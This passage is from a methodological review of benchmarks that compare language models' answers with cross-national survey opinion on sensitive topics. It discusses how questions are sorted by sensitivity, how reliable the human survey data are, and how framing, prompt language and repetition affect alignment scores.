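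The collection is less suitable for comparing topics. It has 183 statements from Germany and 15 from the United Kingdom. Surrogacy has no statements from Germany, France or Turkey, and LGBTQI rights has none from Australia, so a difference between these topics may reflect a difference between countries. The collection also has no harmless topics for comparison and no survey answers as a human reference. Some statements are factual, such as one that says a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth, which is true or false depending on the country's law.

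Five of the researchers labelled the statements by the values at stake, such as "anti-discrimination" or "right to housing", rather than by sensitivity, but their procedure is still instructive. Each person first labelled 50 statements to develop a common list of labels, and then three people independently labelled each statement. They met to discuss unclear cases, revised their work, and still disagreed on 156 statements. After they discussed these, all three agreed on 638 of the 699, or 91 per cent, although the paper gives the figure as 93.72. Before this discussion they had agreed on 78 per cent, which is the better guide to how clear the labels were.

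Pistilli and colleagues also describe the annotators, which few such papers do. All five were White, aged 25 to 45, and living in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so no one living in Turkey or Singapore rated the statements from those countries. A fluent Turkish speaker who lives elsewhere may misjudge what is awkward to discuss in Turkey today.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) used a much larger group of raters in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They collected 343 everyday questions, many of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as grief, honesty and marriage. Each of 1,125 Americans rated ten questions, so each question usually received 32 or 33 ratings. The raters said whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes").

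This rating measures religious relevance, which is related to sensitivity but not the same. People expected religion to come up even in answers to the factual question "How old is the universe?" Across the 343 questions, people's expectations correlated only weakly (0.257) with how often 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, mentioned religion.

The method has two limits that would also apply to ratings of sensitivity. First, the average depends on who is on the panel. Participants who were more religious expected more religion, so a Swedish or Egyptian panel would probably have produced different numbers. Second, an average of 32 ratings is imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a difference of half a point between two questions could plausibly be due to chance. Most questions averaged around 3, so ranking those questions against each other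 would be unreliable.

For their final benchmark, Wingate and colleagues then kept the 150 questions on which models fell furthest short of people's expectations. This is a reasonable way to find cases that developers could improve, but it guarantees a large average gap, so a test of sensitive topics should not select questions this way. Only the full set of 343 questions can show how large the gap is in general, and the researchers had selected even those because religion seemed relevant.

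### Matched control questions

Harmless control questions show whether a model has a problem with sensitive topics or with the test as a whole. Neumann and colleagues asked models to rate how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, answering as a man or as a woman. Their controls were claims such as "A circle is round", which men and women have no reason to rate differently. Three versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 2023 and 2024 still rated the controls significantly differently as a man and as a woman, by 0.20 to 0.38 points on average. On abortion, the difference was between 1.09 and 2.09 points. Without the controls, the whole difference on abortion might have been mistaken for knowledge about American men and women, but some of it apparently came from a general tendency to exaggerate how much the sexes differ.

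A control question about circles can reveal such a habit, but it differs from a question about abortion in almost every respect. A control that isolates the effect of sensitivity should have the same answer scale and nearly the same wording as the sensitive question. The tiers of Zahraei and colleagues do not meet this condition. Their example of a benign question has four options, while the sensitive tier includes ten-point scales and two-option questions.

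Human answers to the two questions should also have a similar distribution. A model that answers 5 to every ten-point question about what is justifiable would appear to match Egyptian opinion on divorce, where the average answer is almost exactly 5. On terrorism, which Zahraei and colleagues include in their sensitive tier, the Egyptian average is 1.1, so the same model would be off by 43 per cent of the scale. It would appear to fail on the sensitive question even though both questions have the same format and it gives the same answer to both.

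The Pew survey offers a better pair. In Indonesia, 93 per cent of people call homosexuality morally unacceptable and 89 per cent say the same of gambling, in the same question format. If Indonesian raters consider gambling the less sensitive subject, it can serve as the control. The scale, the wording and the spread of human answers could not then explain why a model matched Indonesians on gambling but not on homosexuality. The pair would not work in the United States, where the corresponding figures are 39 and 29 per cent and gambling may be far less contentious than in Indonesia. Comparisons with the United States also involve slightly different wording, because the American survey said "morally wrong" where the others said "morally unacceptable", as Evans and colleagues note.

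### A procedure for sorting the questions

1. Choose a definition that fits the purpose of the test and state it. If more than one matters, give each question a separate rating for each. A single combined rating would hide the fact that homosexuality divides South Africans but hardly divides Nigerians.

2. Recruit raters who live in each country, and include people of different sexes, ages and religions. In Greece, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women call homosexuality wrong, so a panel of men could easily misjudge how the subject strikes women.

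3. Publish the instructions, with an example for every level. To measure reluctance, one could ask, "How uneasy would most people here feel if a stranger asked them this?", with 0 for "not at all" and 3 for "most would refuse or hide their opinion". The annotators working for Zahraei and colleagues had to predict whether models would refuse, which requires knowledge of models rather than of the country.

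4. Have the raters work independently, and report their agreement before any discussion, separately for each tier. If there are too many questions for everyone to rate, take similar numbers from each tier. A tier of 29 is small enough to check completely.

5. Set the cut-offs and publish the dated list of questions before running any model. Questions that later turn out to be faulty can be left out of a second analysis, provided that the original result appears beside it.

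6. Pair each sensitive question with a harmless one from the same survey that has the same scale, similar wording and a similar distribution of human answers in that country. Where no such partner exists, report the question separately and leave it out of the comparison between tiers.

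## Checking the human answers on sensitive questions

Sorting and pairing questions carefully helps only if the human survey data are sound. These data tend to be weakest on sensitive topics, because people may hide an opinion or decline to give one, and some national survey teams leave the question out. A question can also mean different things to people in different countries. Any of these problems can change a model's alignment score even if the model stays the same.

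### Answers that people expect others to approve of

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers they think others approve of instead of their own. Suppose that 40 per cent of adults in a country accept homosexuality but only 25 per cent tell an interviewer so. If a test compares models' predictions with the survey answers, a model that predicts 40 per cent is marked 15 points off, although it is right about the country. A model that predicts 25 per cent, perhaps because its training data included the survey's published results, gets a perfect score despite being 15 points off. A model that predicts 30 per cent would also outrank the accurate one.

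One way to look for this bias is to compare the answers of people who talk to an interviewer with those of people who fill in a questionnaire alone. In *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), the Pew Research Center randomly assigned Americans to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or on a website. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average and by up to 18. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have held similar opinions. Some of the gap may still have causes other than this bias, such as reading the options instead of hearing them.

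World Values Survey interviews are mostly face to face, so the answers are open to this bias. The survey's data file for Egypt includes a variable on the privacy of each interview, which allows one check. If people answered a sensitive question differently when someone else could listen, they were probably adjusting their answers. People interviewed alone may also differ in other ways, so the comparison should be between respondents of similar age, sex and household size.

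A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without anyone learning who holds it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. People in the first group see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the second group do the same with a list that also includes the sensitive statement, such as "Homosexuality is acceptable". If the averages are 1.90 and 2.30, the difference of 0.40 means that about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 25 per cent agree when asked directly, the estimated bias in the direct answers is 15 percentage points.

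A list experiment works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four. Someone who agrees with all five also reveals their answer to the sensitive one, so researchers include statements that few people would accept together. Hiding individual answers also makes the estimate less precise. With 600 people in each group and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for a direct question put to all 1,200. The method also yields a single percentage instead of a distribution over ten answer options, so it can show that a human reference is faulty but can't replace it.

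Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) used the list method with 2,516 Americans in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated*. The comparison group answered privately on a computer, but the share who disapproved of having an openly gay manager was still 67 per cent higher with the list method, and the share who reported that they were not heterosexual was 65 per cent higher (both relative increases, not percentage points). Some people had apparently hidden their disapproval or their sexuality even in private, so a questionnaire that people complete alone does not guarantee honest answers.

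The bias is usually smaller than these results might suggest. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the difference was typically below 10 percentage points, and about zero in some fields. The invented gap of 15 points is therefore fairly large, and a list experiment with 1,200 people would often be too imprecise to detect a typical gap.

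The direction of the bias probably varies by country. In Sweden the respectable answer on homosexuality is acceptance, and in Egypt it is rejection. If respondents in both countries lean towards the respectable answer, surveys overstate the difference between them, and a model that predicts a smaller difference may be more accurate than its score suggests.

### Refusals and "don't know" answers

Some respondents give no answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports how often this happened in the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. At least half of them answered all 47 questions on values and opinions. But 14.9 per cent did not place themselves on a scale from left to right, and 13.2 per cent gave no answer when asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual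 harassment at work. The non-response rate for every other question was below 10 per cent.

The language models in the study often refused the same questions. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions, including both of these, that at least one model had refused on all 20 attempts. This let them score every model on the same set, but it also removed some of the questions people are most reluctant to answer. The models' scores on the remaining questions are therefore weak evidence about sensitive topics.

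"Don't know" can also be an honest answer. When the World Values Survey asked people in Egypt how much confidence they had in the World Health Organization, 702 of 1,200 said they did not know. Many had presumably never thought about it. The 154 people who expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence made up 13 per cent of all respondents but 31 per cent of those who gave an opinion. The usual calculation leaves out the "don't know" answers, so a model that predicted that 31 per cent of Egyptians trust the organisation would match it but badly overstate how many do.

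The codes for missing answers can also distort averages. In the Egyptian file, "don't know" is coded as -1 and "no answer" as -2. On the confidence question, the real answers run from 1 to 4 and average 3.07. Including the missing-answer codes lowers the average to 0.68, which is below the lowest option on the scale. Most people would notice that error, but they might miss it on a question that nearly everyone answered. A script that works for one country can also fail for another. The World Values Survey's file for Kazakhstan treats missing answers on casual sex as invalid, while the Egyptian file counts its negative codes as valid values.

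Missing answers could change the results considerably. In Kazakhstan, 120 of 1,276 people, or 9.4 per cent, have no valid answer on whether casual sex is justifiable. Suppose that 30 per cent of those who did answer find it acceptable. The share among all respondents would then be 27.2 per cent if everyone with a missing answer rejects it, and 36.6 per cent if they all accept it. When a model's prediction lies in that range, the missing answers alone could explain its error. The range is too wide to be a good estimate, but calculating it requires no guess about why people did not answer.

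### Questions that interviewers did not ask

Some human answers are missing because the survey team removed the question. The World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report* for Egypt's Wave 7 survey lists 36 questions that the national team left out, all with the same explanation: "Sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons". The list gives only question numbers, so readers have to look up the wording in the master questionnaire. The table shows the subjects of most of the omitted questions.

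| Subject | Questions left out in Egypt |
|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Whether homosexuality, prostitution, sex before marriage and casual sex are justifiable; whether homosexual couples are as good parents as others |
| Religion | Belief in God; whether one's own religion is the only acceptable one |
| Confidence in institutions | The armed forces, the police, the courts, the government and elections |
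| Corruption | How many state and local officials, business executives, civil servants and journalists are corrupt; how often people pay bribes |
| Power of the state | Army rule; the government's right to monitor people; satisfaction with the political system |

The 2024 study of Egypt and the United States by AlKhamissi and colleagues did not include the question on homosexuality among its 30 questions. They could not have used it, because no Egyptian in that wave of the survey had answered it. The survey that researchers most often use to test models on Egypt has no Egyptian answers to several of the questions most relevant to the claim about sensitive topics.

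The omissions don't follow a simple rule. Interviewers did ask Egyptians whether abortion, divorce and a man beating his wife are justifiable, and whether they would object to having homosexuals as neighbours. The World Values Survey's list of variables for Egypt also lacks questions about having unmarried couples as neighbours and about one's position on the left-right political scale, and the team's report mentions neither. Researchers should therefore check the data file as well as the documentation.

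Egypt's list of omitted questions seems to have grown. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue entry for the previous wave, *World Values Survey 2012*, lists 16 variables that the team excluded "for security reasons". IHSN's entry for the wave before that, *World Values Survey 2008*, states that a country may omit at most 12 questions. If that limit still applied in 2018, Egypt omitted three times as many questions as it allowed.

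Other countries leave out questions too, though finding out which takes more work. The World Values Survey's catalogue lists 348 variables in China's Wave 7 file and 419 in Egypt's. The difference is a reason to compare the two lists, but some variables record regional questions or interview details, so the totals alone don't show how many core questions are missing. Pooled files can hide the problem completely. In IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013), 33,431 of 257,597 cases, or 13 per cent, have no valid answer on homosexuality, and the total doesn't separate people who declined to answer from people who weren't asked.

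When a country's answers are missing, using a neighbouring country's answers instead assumes part of what the test is meant to measure. In Jordan, 1,077 of 1,203 people told the World Values Survey that homosexuality is never justifiable, and only eight said they did not know. Egyptian opinion may well be similar, but a test that used Jordan's figures for Egypt could not detect a model that treats all Arab countries as alike.

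Before scoring anything, a researcher can make a table showing which questions each national team asked. GESIS publishes results by country for the questions that the World Values Survey shares with the European Values Study, which makes part of this quick. Comparisons between countries should then use only the questions asked in all of them and report how many were dropped from each sensitivity tier. If a tier loses most of its questions in one country, the survey cannot support a comparison of that country on that tier.

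### When the same question measures different things

Even when people in two countries answer the same question frankly, their answers may not be comparable. "Justifiable" might suggest "legal" to people in one place and "forgivable" to people in another. Measurement invariance is the property of a set of questions that measures the same thing in the same way in every group. To test for it, researchers treat each answer as

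answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + error

where the attitude is the underlying view that several questions are supposed to share, *b* is how strongly the answer depends on it, and *a* is the average answer of someone whose attitude is zero. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country. Metric invariance means that *b* is also the same everywhere, and scalar invariance that *a* is the same as well.

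Comparing national averages requires scalar invariance. Suppose a person's answer equals *a* + *b* × attitude, and *b* is 1 in two countries, but *a* is 3 in one and 4 in the other. Two people with the same attitude of 2 will then answer 5 and 6. A model that answers 5 will match the first person but not the second, even though both people have the same attitude.

Wightman and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well existing surveys meet these conditions. Alemán and Woods (2016) warned that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack both configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. However, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) found metric invariance for 21 questions on personal values in the European Social Survey. Wightman and colleagues conclude that the concepts are stable enough across the countries they study. That seems too generous, because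 metric invariance isn't enough for comparing averages, and the finding about advanced democracies may not extend to some countries in their sample, such as Ukraine, Serbia and Montenegro.

Survey researchers disagree about how much a failed test matters. In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart argue that many failures result from arithmetic rather than differences in understanding. In Jordan, for example, nine in ten people choose the same end of the scale on homosexuality. Their answers vary so little that the question will appear only loosely connected with other questions about tolerance. In a country with more varied opinions, the connection will look much stronger, even if people in both countries understand the question in the same way. Welzel and his co-authors add that a scale can fail the test and still relate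 to other features of societies as theory predicts.

Meuleman and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that statistical models designed for ordered answer options can handle answers crowded at one end. They also argue that a plausible relationship with an outside variable does not establish that a scale measures the same thing everywhere. Neither a failed test nor the alternative explanation settles whether Jordanians understood a question as Swedes do, and the tests are least informative on topics where a society is almost unanimous.

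How much this threatens a test of a language model depends on the test's aim. If a model has to predict how Egyptians answered a question in Arabic, their answers are the right standard however they understood the question. The same is true when a researcher compares two models on one country's answers. It becomes a problem when the researcher concludes that a model's values are closer to America's than to Egypt's, because that assumes the same number on the scale stands for the same view in both countries.

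Some checks take less work than a full statistical analysis. One is to read the national questionnaire, since translators sometimes adapt the questions as well as translate them. In an earlier Egyptian round of the World Values Survey, the team rephrased some questions "to fit the Egyptian situation" after a trial with 300 people. Another check is to ask a few dozen people in each country to explain in their own words what a question was asking. If the explanations differ systematically between countries, the question should not be used to compare them.

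### Whose answers count

Most tests compare a model with a whole country. To see what this misses, Wightman and colleagues gave each of the 50,116 respondents in the European Social Survey an alignment score for each of ten systems. The systems were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two DeepSeek models, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked each system every question 20 times in English, with neutral framing, and compared its most frequent answer with the respondent's.

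They then tried to predict people's scores from their country alone. Country explained 7.3 per cent of the variation in scores for Mistral Large and 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other systems between 15 and 22 per cent. A set of 15 social characteristics, among them education, income and religion, explained about as much as country or less. With both together, the figure ranged from 27.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. (All of these percentages concern how closely people match a model. They do not show how much of people's values depends on where they live.)

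For every system, country and the 15 characteristics together left more than half of the variation between people unexplained. Country still mattered more than any single characteristic. Averaged over the ten systems, Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians on a scale from 0 to 1. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, people who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest, and women scored 0.01 higher than men. When the researchers reweighted the national samples to give them a similar social make-up, the differences between countries barely shrank.

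For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less on the 21 questions about personal values (such as whether the respondent resembles someone who wants to be rich) than on the full set. The full set also covers public issues such as the European Union, climate policy and gender equality, where national politics and media probably have more influence. A finding that country matters most may therefore depend on how many contested political questions a test contains.

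How people use a scale can also affect their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle, so people who tend to choose the ends will look far from these models even when they lean the same way. Wightman and colleagues found that this did not explain their main results, though it may explain part of the differences between groups for those two models.

The makeup of the survey sample also affects the comparison. Egypt's Wave 7 team approached 1,671 households and completed 1,200 interviews, according to the World Values Survey Association, and 370 households or people refused. The team also replaced 17 of its sampling points for security reasons. The sample had a larger share of people with university-level education than the population (22.5 against 15.5 per cent) and a smaller share with no education (19.9 against 25.8 per cent). If models agree more with educated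 people in Egypt, as they do in Europe, this sample slightly overstates how closely they match Egyptians' views. The data file includes weights, and researchers should check whether these correct the imbalance.

When results from several countries are combined, the weights determine how much each country's answers count. Wightman and colleagues corrected the social make-up of each national sample but did not adjust for population, so that large countries would not dominate. A country's influence on the overall average therefore depends on how many people its survey team interviewed. Italy, with 2,865 respondents, counts about four times as much as Cyprus, with 685. Averaging the countries' scores would give each country equal influence, while weighting by population would give each European equal influence. Either is defensible, depending on whether the average is meant to represent countries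 or people.

### Testing whether a group shares one set of answers

Comparing a model with "the Egyptian answer" presupposes that there is one. Cultural consensus theory, a method that anthropologists developed in the 1980s, can test this. It assumes that if a group shares a set of answers, two people agree only because each of them knows the shared answers. People who know them well will therefore agree with each other more often than with people who don't.

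The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of respondents' answers. If the group shares a single set of answers, each correlation should be roughly the product of two numbers, one for each person. The theory calls this number a person's cultural competence, meaning how close their answers are to the shared pattern, not whether they are right. For example, if two people have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, their answers should correlate at about 0.72. A factor analysis then checks how well one number per person accounts for all the correlations. By convention, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, and no one's score should be clearly negative. If the test succeeds, the researcher estimates the shared answers by averaging everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence.

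Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to 146 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered as people from each country under six different prompts, giving 60 sets of answers per country. They analysed the human and model answers separately, then compared the shared answers from each group and how much of the variation the first factor explained.

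The table gives results for five of the 12 subject areas, with the less diverse countries first and the more diverse ones second. A positive number in the last column means the models' answers were more uniform than people's.

| Subject | Questions with the same shared answer | Models' first factor minus people's, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +12.1 / +22.8 |
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +17.6 / +16.7 |
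| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +15.0 / +20.2 |
| Ethical values and norms | 50% / 34% | -21.6 / -10.1 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | -30.5 / -3.1 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same shared answers as people but agreed with one another more than people do. On science, they also agreed with one another, but often on an answer that people don't share. The ethics row is the most relevant to sensitive topics because it includes the survey's questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce. There the models matched between a third and half of the shared answers and agreed with one another less than people do, which doesn't fit the usual complaint that models make human opinion look more uniform than it is.

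These comparisons are rough. Pothugunta and Lalor round the shared answers to whole numbers before comparing them, which makes a match much easier on the four-point corruption scale than on the ten-point scales used for science and ethics. The well-being questions include the one about going without food, which is not a value question. The 60 sets of model answers come from ten models given six prompts each, so they are not independent. The method also needs complete data, so the researchers removed everyone with a missing answer, including people who avoided a sensitive question.

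The study also leaves open whether the people in each country shared one set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor report the difference between models and people, but not how well a single factor fits the people's answers. Their formula for competence also drops the minus signs from people's scores on that factor, which would reveal two opposing camps. If half the people in a country rate a series of actions 1, 10, 1, 10 and the other half rate them 10, 1, 10, 1, one factor explains the pattern perfectly, with positive scores for one camp and negative scores for the other. Without the signs, everyone appears equally competent, and the "shared" answer to each question is 5.5, which nobody gave. Anyone who uses the method to check a human reference should keep the signs and report how well one factor fits the people's answers before comparing a model with their average.

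## Asking the questions: framing, language and repetition

Even when the questions are sorted well and the human answers are sound, the result depends on how the researcher asks the model the questions. The framing, the language of the prompt and the exact wording can each change an alignment score, and the change is larger on some topics than on others. Two careful tests of the same model can therefore produce different results on whether it does worse on sensitive topics.

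### How framing changes the score

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared framings directly. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The test covered 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada, and each question came in four versions:

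- neutral framing in the local language, with no country mentioned
- the same question with a statement that the user is from the country
- persona framing
- observer framing, which asked how a person from the country would answer

The 21,008 responses work out to one answer from each model to each version of each question in each combination. The second version imitates a chatbot that has information about where its user lives. The researchers point out that it is unclear whether the answer should change in that case, since a Jordanian who asks whether divorce is acceptable has not asked what Jordanians think.

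For each question, Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance between the model's neutral English answer and the human response distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured the same distance for the answer to each of the four versions and subtracted it from the first. If the neutral English answer is 0.34 away from Jordanians' answers and the observer answer is 0.27 away, the gain is 0.07. A negative gain means that the prompt moved the model away from the people it was supposed to match.

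| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | -0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.034 | -0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Observer framing worked best for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which all three ways of mentioning the country worked about equally well. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat persona framing in all 13 combinations. Gemini's result is less impressive, though, because only 79 per cent of its observer prompts produced a usable answer, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4.

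The prompts also changed answers much more than they improved them. Persona framing shifted Claude's answers by 0.192 on average but brought them only 0.019 closer to people's. Naming a country can therefore change a model's answers a lot even if the model has little information about the people there.

Some of the advantage of observer framing may come from the scoring. On an ordered scale, a single answer is scored by its average distance from all the respondents' answers, which is smallest at the median. This favors a model asked to predict a stranger's answer, because the sensible guess is near the middle of the country's opinions. A model playing a Jordanian can realistically give any answer that some Jordanians give, but it scores worse if that answer is unusual.

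The gains were mostly on questions about religiosity, gender roles, and the value of work and material security, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains. The models' default answers on religion and similar subjects differ visibly from the answers people there give, which left more room for improvement. A test of Jordan with neutral framing could therefore find that a model does worst on religion and gender. With observer framing, much of that gap might disappear, and the model could instead do worst on trust in institutions.

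Framing also changes how scores compare across sensitivity tiers in the figures Zahraei and colleagues published for the Middle East and North Africa. Compared with neutral framing, observer framing raised the average score by 0.115 on benign questions, 0.030 on moderate ones and 0.081 on sensitive ones. Persona framing raised it by 0.084, 0.020 and 0.031. Scores on sensitive questions therefore rose by 0.034 less than scores on benign questions with observer framing, and by 0.053 less with persona framing.

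In Zahraei and colleagues' results, observer framing has its largest advantage over persona framing on sensitive questions. The advantage is partial, because observer answers came closer to each country's average but reproduced the spread of opinion slightly less well. The scores also cover only the questions that models answered, and framing affects how many they refuse. Zahraei and colleagues write that framing barely matters outside the sensitive tier, but their own figures for the benign questions contradict this.

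### Prompting in the local language

It seems natural to ask about Egypt in Arabic, since Egyptians answered the survey in Arabic. The evidence on whether this helps is contradictory.

Liu and colleagues found that switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 cases. A case was one of eight models answering for one of ten countries under one of three kinds of prompt: no identity, a persona, or a persona with five examples of the country's real survey results. Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by 0.050 on average. Nearly all of their 26 models did worse, including those built for Arabic. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

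| | Liu and colleagues | Zahraei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese, Portuguese | Arabic, Persian, Turkish |
| Models | Mostly large | Mostly 32 billion parameters or fewer |
| Source of the translated questions | The survey's own questionnaires | Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked by bilingual speakers |
| What the model gives | A percentage for each option | One answer |
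| What the score compares | The whole response distribution | The answer and the country's average |

The 82 per cent includes improvements of any size, and most were small. When the prompt gave no identity, switching to Chinese raised the eight models' average score for China by 0.024, and switching to German raised their average score for Germany by 0.020. For GPT-5, the newest model in the test, using the local language added only 0.003 for China and 0.0001 for Germany once the prompt assigned a persona.

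The conflict may arise because the language of a prompt can suggest a country. Japanese points to Japan, but Arabic could point to any of the 14 Arabic-speaking countries in the other study. When Zahraei and colleagues prompted models in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 countries on 66.5 per cent of the questions, even though the prompts named the country. Some of these matches are harmless, because neighbouring countries can have similar averages. But the figure was 46.5 per cent in English, so changing only the language made the models less able to distinguish between countries such as Iraq and Sudan. ALLaM, a model trained specifically for Arabic, gave identical answers on only 22.6 per cent of the questions.

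But this explanation doesn't account for the lower scores. In that study, Persian and Turkish were each used for only one country, yet the models' scores fell more in those languages than in Arabic. Weaker language ability is a likelier cause, though the researchers say they cannot separate it from weaker cultural understanding.

Better language ability does not reliably produce a closer match to human values either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared the two in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It found a positive relationship in Google's Gemma models but no consistent one in OpenAI's models or the open OLMo models. The two could still be linked in models with weak language ability, since a model that misreads a question is unlikely to match anyone's answer.

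Differences in scoring could also contribute. A model might spread its percentages more widely in the local language while keeping the same average. Its score can then improve if the researcher compares whole distributions, but it will not change if the researcher compares only averages.

The results of Wedgwood and colleagues fall between the two. Using the local language, with no other change, shifted the match by between -0.034 and +0.012, and three of the four models got slightly worse. (Three of the 13 combinations were already in English, which presumably pulls these averages towards zero.) Together, the studies give no reason to expect the local language to improve a current model's score. It raised the scores of somewhat older models in widely used languages by about 0.02, and lowered those of mostly small models in Arabic, Persian and Turkish by more than that. Naming the country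 usually matters more, as the earlier test of ten models in 11 languages also found.

A researcher who tests a model on Egypt in Arabic and on the United States in English could easily mistake a language problem for a cultural one. A model that would score 0.80 for both countries in English might score 0.75 for Egypt in Arabic, and the difference would look like a bias towards American values.

It is less clear whether the language also creates a gap between topics. In a table that Zahraei and colleagues label as covering the sensitive questions, using the local language lowers the score by 0.019 with persona framing and 0.033 with observer framing, less than the overall drop of 0.050. But elsewhere they describe one of these figures as an overall average, so the comparison is uncertain. With persona framing, the models also refused 24.1 per cent of sensitive questions in English but only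 16.2 per cent in the local languages, so the English and local-language scores cover different sets of answers.

### Whether the answers stay the same

A model's single answer to one wording of a question may not represent what it usually answers. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this with about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions and sorted the topics into controversial ones, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. "Controversial" here means that people agree less widely about the topic.

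The researchers compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the distribution of answers never changes and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between support and opposition.

Large models such as Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o were fairly consistent. On related questions about controversial American topics, Llama 3's average inconsistency was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human participants. Its inconsistency varied widely by topic, and was about 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17 per cent more consistent. The answer format affected some models more than others. A version of Llama 2 tuned for Japanese was 57 per cent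 more consistent across related questions when it picked an option than when it wrote a free answer.

The difference in consistency between controversial and uncontroversial topics may be partly an artefact of how the questions were worded. Among the American questions, answering "yes" meant supporting the topic in 94 per cent of the uncontroversial questions but only 65 per cent of the controversial ones. A model that tends to say yes would therefore look consistent on national parks and inconsistent on euthanasia. The models are also more than two years old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The study is still useful, mainly because it shows that consistency can differ by topic, which a test of sensitive questions has to check.

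*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) puts models under more pressure by asking them to defend opposing sides of the same issue. Its prompts, about 115,000 pairs, are drawn from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are necessary and beneficial. A judge model rates how well the two responses agree, and the average runs from 0 for complete contradiction to 100 for complete agreement.

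Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 for consistency and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66, while GPT-5 scored 26 and GPT-4o scored 25. Qwen3-235B scored 43 without extended reasoning and 57 with it. These scores partly measure refusals, because a pair counts as fully consistent if the model refuses both prompts and as half consistent if it refuses one. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest score, 69, but about 30 of those points came from refusals, compared with about 7 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the pairs where neither of these two models refused, both scored roughly 70.

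A low score on VAL-Bench is weak evidence that a model would change its answers in a survey. The prompts tell the model which position to defend, so a model that follows instructions will argue both sides. The survey's question about divorce contains no such instruction. The benchmark does show that some models readily adopt a position suggested by the prompt, so even a slightly leading paraphrase could affect their answers.

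Gupta and colleagues also found that models, including those that almost never refused, were more consistent on better-known disputes. This is compatible with the finding about controversial topics, because every question in VAL-Bench is about a dispute and a well-known dispute isn't necessarily a sensitive one.

The length of the answer can matter too. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small models, including Llama 3 8B, 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. In the short version, the model chose one of two actions, and the researchers inferred from its choices which of 301 values it favoured. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and the researchers inferred its values from which arguments came first. The rankings of values from the short and long versions were only weakly correlated. Among the long versions, the rankings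 from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the ranking from 5.

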